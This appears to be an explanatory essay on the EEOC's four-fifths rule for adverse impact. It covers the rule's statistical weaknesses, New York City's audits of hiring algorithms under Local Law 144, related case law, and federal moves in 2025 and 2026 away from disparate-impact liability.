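With 20 applicants in each group, the rule wrongly flags our group almost a quarter of the time and misses a real disparity more than a third of the time. Adding groups makes false alarms more common, because the rule compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate. With five groups of 20, all with a true selection rate of 50 per cent, the chance of wrongly flagging our group doubles to 46 per cent.

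When numbers are small, the regulation allows results from a longer period, or from the same procedure elsewhere, to be considered. Ten hiring rounds with 20 applicants per group provide as much information as one round with 200 per group, if the employer has not changed the procedure in between.

### Why the agencies did not use a significance test

A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. By convention, the gap is significant if this would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. Some employers and professionals wanted the agencies to use such a test, while some civil rights groups thought the four-fifths rule allowed unlawful discrimination. The EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (1978) rejected both positions. It explained that most employers do not select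 enough people for most jobs to rely mainly on statistical significance.

The next table shows how the two methods differ if the employer selects half of the first group. It uses the standard z-test for two proportions.

| Applicants in each group | Selected from first group | Rule flags second group at | Test flags second group at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 7 or fewer | 4 or fewer |
| 200 | 100 | 79 or fewer | 80 or fewer |
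| 10,000 | 5,000 | 3,999 or fewer | 4,861 or fewer |

The agencies were right that a significance test would overlook many real disparities at small employers. But the impact ratio is least reliable in small samples, so the four-fifths rule catches more of those disparities only by raising more false alarms. In large samples, the significance test errs by flagging small differences. If an employer selects 50 per cent of one group and 48 per cent of another, from 10,000 applicants each, the impact ratio is 0.96, yet the difference is highly significant.

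An auditor could report the ratio with a confidence interval to show both the size of the gap and its uncertainty. If the employer selects 7 of 20 applicants from one group and 10 of 20 from the other, the ratio is 0.70 and an approximate 95 per cent interval runs from 0.33 to 1.47. If it selects 70 of 200 and 100 of 200, the ratio is the same but the interval runs from 0.55 to 0.88.

The rule has problems that more data would not fix. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) calls the rule intuitively appealing but finds many ambiguities in its definition and use. The result also depends on comparing selection rates instead of rejection rates. If 99 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of another pass a background check, the impact ratio is 0.81, which satisfies the rule, even though members of the second group are twenty times as likely to be rejected.

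### Audits of hiring algorithms

Employers now use software to sort applications and score candidates. The EEOC noted in its guidance on these tools that employers hope to save time, increase objectivity or reduce bias. The legal publisher JD Supra reported that the guidance applied the 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, to algorithms that make or inform employment decisions.

New York City went further with Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to replace or substantially assist human decisions on hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year and must publish a summary. The summary must give impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women, which the federal agencies did not require. Smaller categories reveal disparities that broad ones can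 hide, but their ratios have more sampling error.

The city requires employers to report the ratio but sets no minimum. Under this law, an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help someone bring a claim under another law. Readers of the summary have to interpret the ratio themselves, and many will probably use 0.8 as the threshold.

For a tool that scores candidates, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This measure can miss disparities among the people an employer hires. Suppose two groups of equal size have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and their averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. About 54 per cent of one group and 46 per cent of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top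 5 per cent of all candidates, it interviews 6.0 per cent of the first group and 4.0 per cent of the second, and the ratio is 0.66.

### Qualifications and applicants

The impact ratio uses the number of applicants and the number of people selected in each of two groups. It doesn't include anyone's qualifications. In the next table, each group has 100 applicants, and everyone the employer hires is qualified.

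| Employer | Group A: qualified | Group A: hired | Group B: qualified | Group B: hired | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0.50 |
| Second | 40 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 1.00 |

The first employer fails the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.50, even though it hires everyone who has the licence the job requires. The second has a perfect ratio of 1.00, even though it turns away 20 qualified people from group B and none from group A. If the first employer's licence had nothing to do with the job, requiring it would be the kind of barrier that *Griggs* prohibits, but the ratio would still be 0.50.

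The ratio also depends on who applies. Suppose 100 men and 20 women apply for jobs, and the employer hires half of each. After a recruiting campaign, another 20 women apply and the employer hires four of them. It has hired more women, but their selection rate has fallen from 50 to 35 per cent and the ratio from 1 to 0.70. Another employer might have such a bad reputation that only four women apply. If it hires two of them and half the men, its ratio is also 1. The EEOC foresaw both problems in 1978 and warned against applying the rule automatically.

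### Equal treatment or equal results

The dispute over disparate impact is about what equal opportunity requires. One view is that an employer must treat all applicants alike, whatever group they belong to. Another is that large differences in hiring rates between groups are themselves a failure of equal opportunity unless the employer has a good reason for them.

The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, takes the first view in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It holds that the Constitution and Title VII guarantee equal treatment, not equal outcomes. It accepts disparate impact only as a way to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination.

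The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* objects that qualified workers often lose jobs because of requirements unrelated to the work, such as unnecessary degrees, credit checks and AI reviews of résumés. This argument depends on the premise that an employer can deny people a fair chance without meaning to, which is the main point of disagreement between the two sides. It does not depend on the view that every group should have the same selection rate.

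*Griggs* supports the Center on this point. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company because of the effects of its requirements. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the finding of no intent was doubtful, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. The Office also presumes that aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements are related to the job, which is difficult to reconcile with the *Griggs* ruling against a diploma requirement and an intelligence test.

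The 1978 guidelines on disparate impact usually spared an employer from scrutiny if its overall results met the four-fifths rule, even when one part of the selection process did not. Employees' representatives objected that rights belong to individuals, so hiring some members of a group does not excuse discrimination against others. The Supreme Court agreed in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). A state agency had used a written test for promotion that 54 per cent of Black candidates and 80 per cent of white candidates passed, a ratio of 0.68. It then promoted 23 per cent of all the Black candidates and 14 per cent of the white ones. The Court held that the Black candidates who failed the test could still sue, although their group had done better overall.

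A ratio cannot resolve these disputes. Someone who cares about equal treatment needs to know whether the employer would have decided differently if an applicant had belonged to another group. Someone who objects to unnecessary barriers needs evidence of what the job requires. Someone who wants equal results still has to choose which populations to compare, because a group can have the same selection rate as others even when hardly any of its members apply.

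### Meeting the ratio by hiring fewer people

Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 35 of 100 from another. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.70, and the employer has at least three ways to raise it above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80.

| Change | First group | Second group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select six more from the second group | 50 | 41 | 0.82 |
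| Move three places between the groups | 47 | 38 | 0.81 |
| Select seven fewer from the first group | 43 | 35 | 0.81 |

The last change is levelling down, since seven people lose jobs and nobody gains one. The ratio gives the employer no reason to prefer the first change, which costs more in wages. Replacing an unnecessary test with a better one might also raise the ratio, but it takes more work than changing the list of names.

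White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, did better than others on a promotion exam. The city feared a disparate-impact claim and threw out the results, so the candidates who had earned promotion did not get it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that throwing out the results was itself unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose such a claim.

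The Office of Legal Counsel considers the fundamental problem with disparate-impact liability to be that employers make decisions based on race to avoid being sued. It adds that virtually every employment practice has some adverse impact on some group. The incentive is real, and the sampling figures show that small employers could face it even when they treat everyone alike. However, the guidelines let an employer keep a practice that fails the ratio by showing that it predicts or measures job performance, so the strength of the incentive depends on how hard that is to show. The Office counts 19 to 34 "essential" requirements for documenting a study used to show this, depending on the type of study, and its complaint about the burden is reasonable. Simpler requirements would reduce the incentive without excusing tests that have little to do with the work.

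### Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Mondaq's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*). That September, Littler Mendelson reported that the EEOC would close almost all pending charges that alleged only disparate impact. The affected workers could still sue on their own.

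The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on 9 June 2026, declaring the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional. The opinion would require an employer to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The Justice Department said that businesses could now use aptitude tests and criminal-background checks, and that a difference in results between groups would not by itself violate Title VII. The opinion does not have the weight of a court ruling, as CBS News pointed out, but it will probably make claims brought through the EEOC harder to win.

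The EEOC's only Democratic appointee, Kalpana Kotagal, opposed the agency's move away from disparate impact. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, she warned that employers increasingly use AI tools that can be biased. An algorithm can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it, so a policy focused mainly on intent may miss the problem.

The agencies have also begun to withdraw the 1978 guidelines. The National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* reports that the federal personnel office removed its references to them in July 2026, and that the Labor Department's repeal of its version took effect on 26 October. The EEOC sent its repeal to the White House for review on 16 October, and planned to complete it in November and put it into effect in January 2027. Until the repeal takes effect,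 the EEOC's version applies to private employers. Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026) reports that the EEOC also voted on 28 October to withdraw its guidance on applicants' criminal records.

None of these steps changes Title VII. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims, and some states have strengthened their own laws. The federal government can still use the statistics too. The National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) explains that a large disparity an employer can't explain may serve as evidence of intentional discrimination.

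A separate EEOC proposal would end the guidelines' requirement to keep data that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. Many employers could then stop collecting the figures needed to calculate an impact ratio, but employers covered by Local Law 144 would still need them for their audits.
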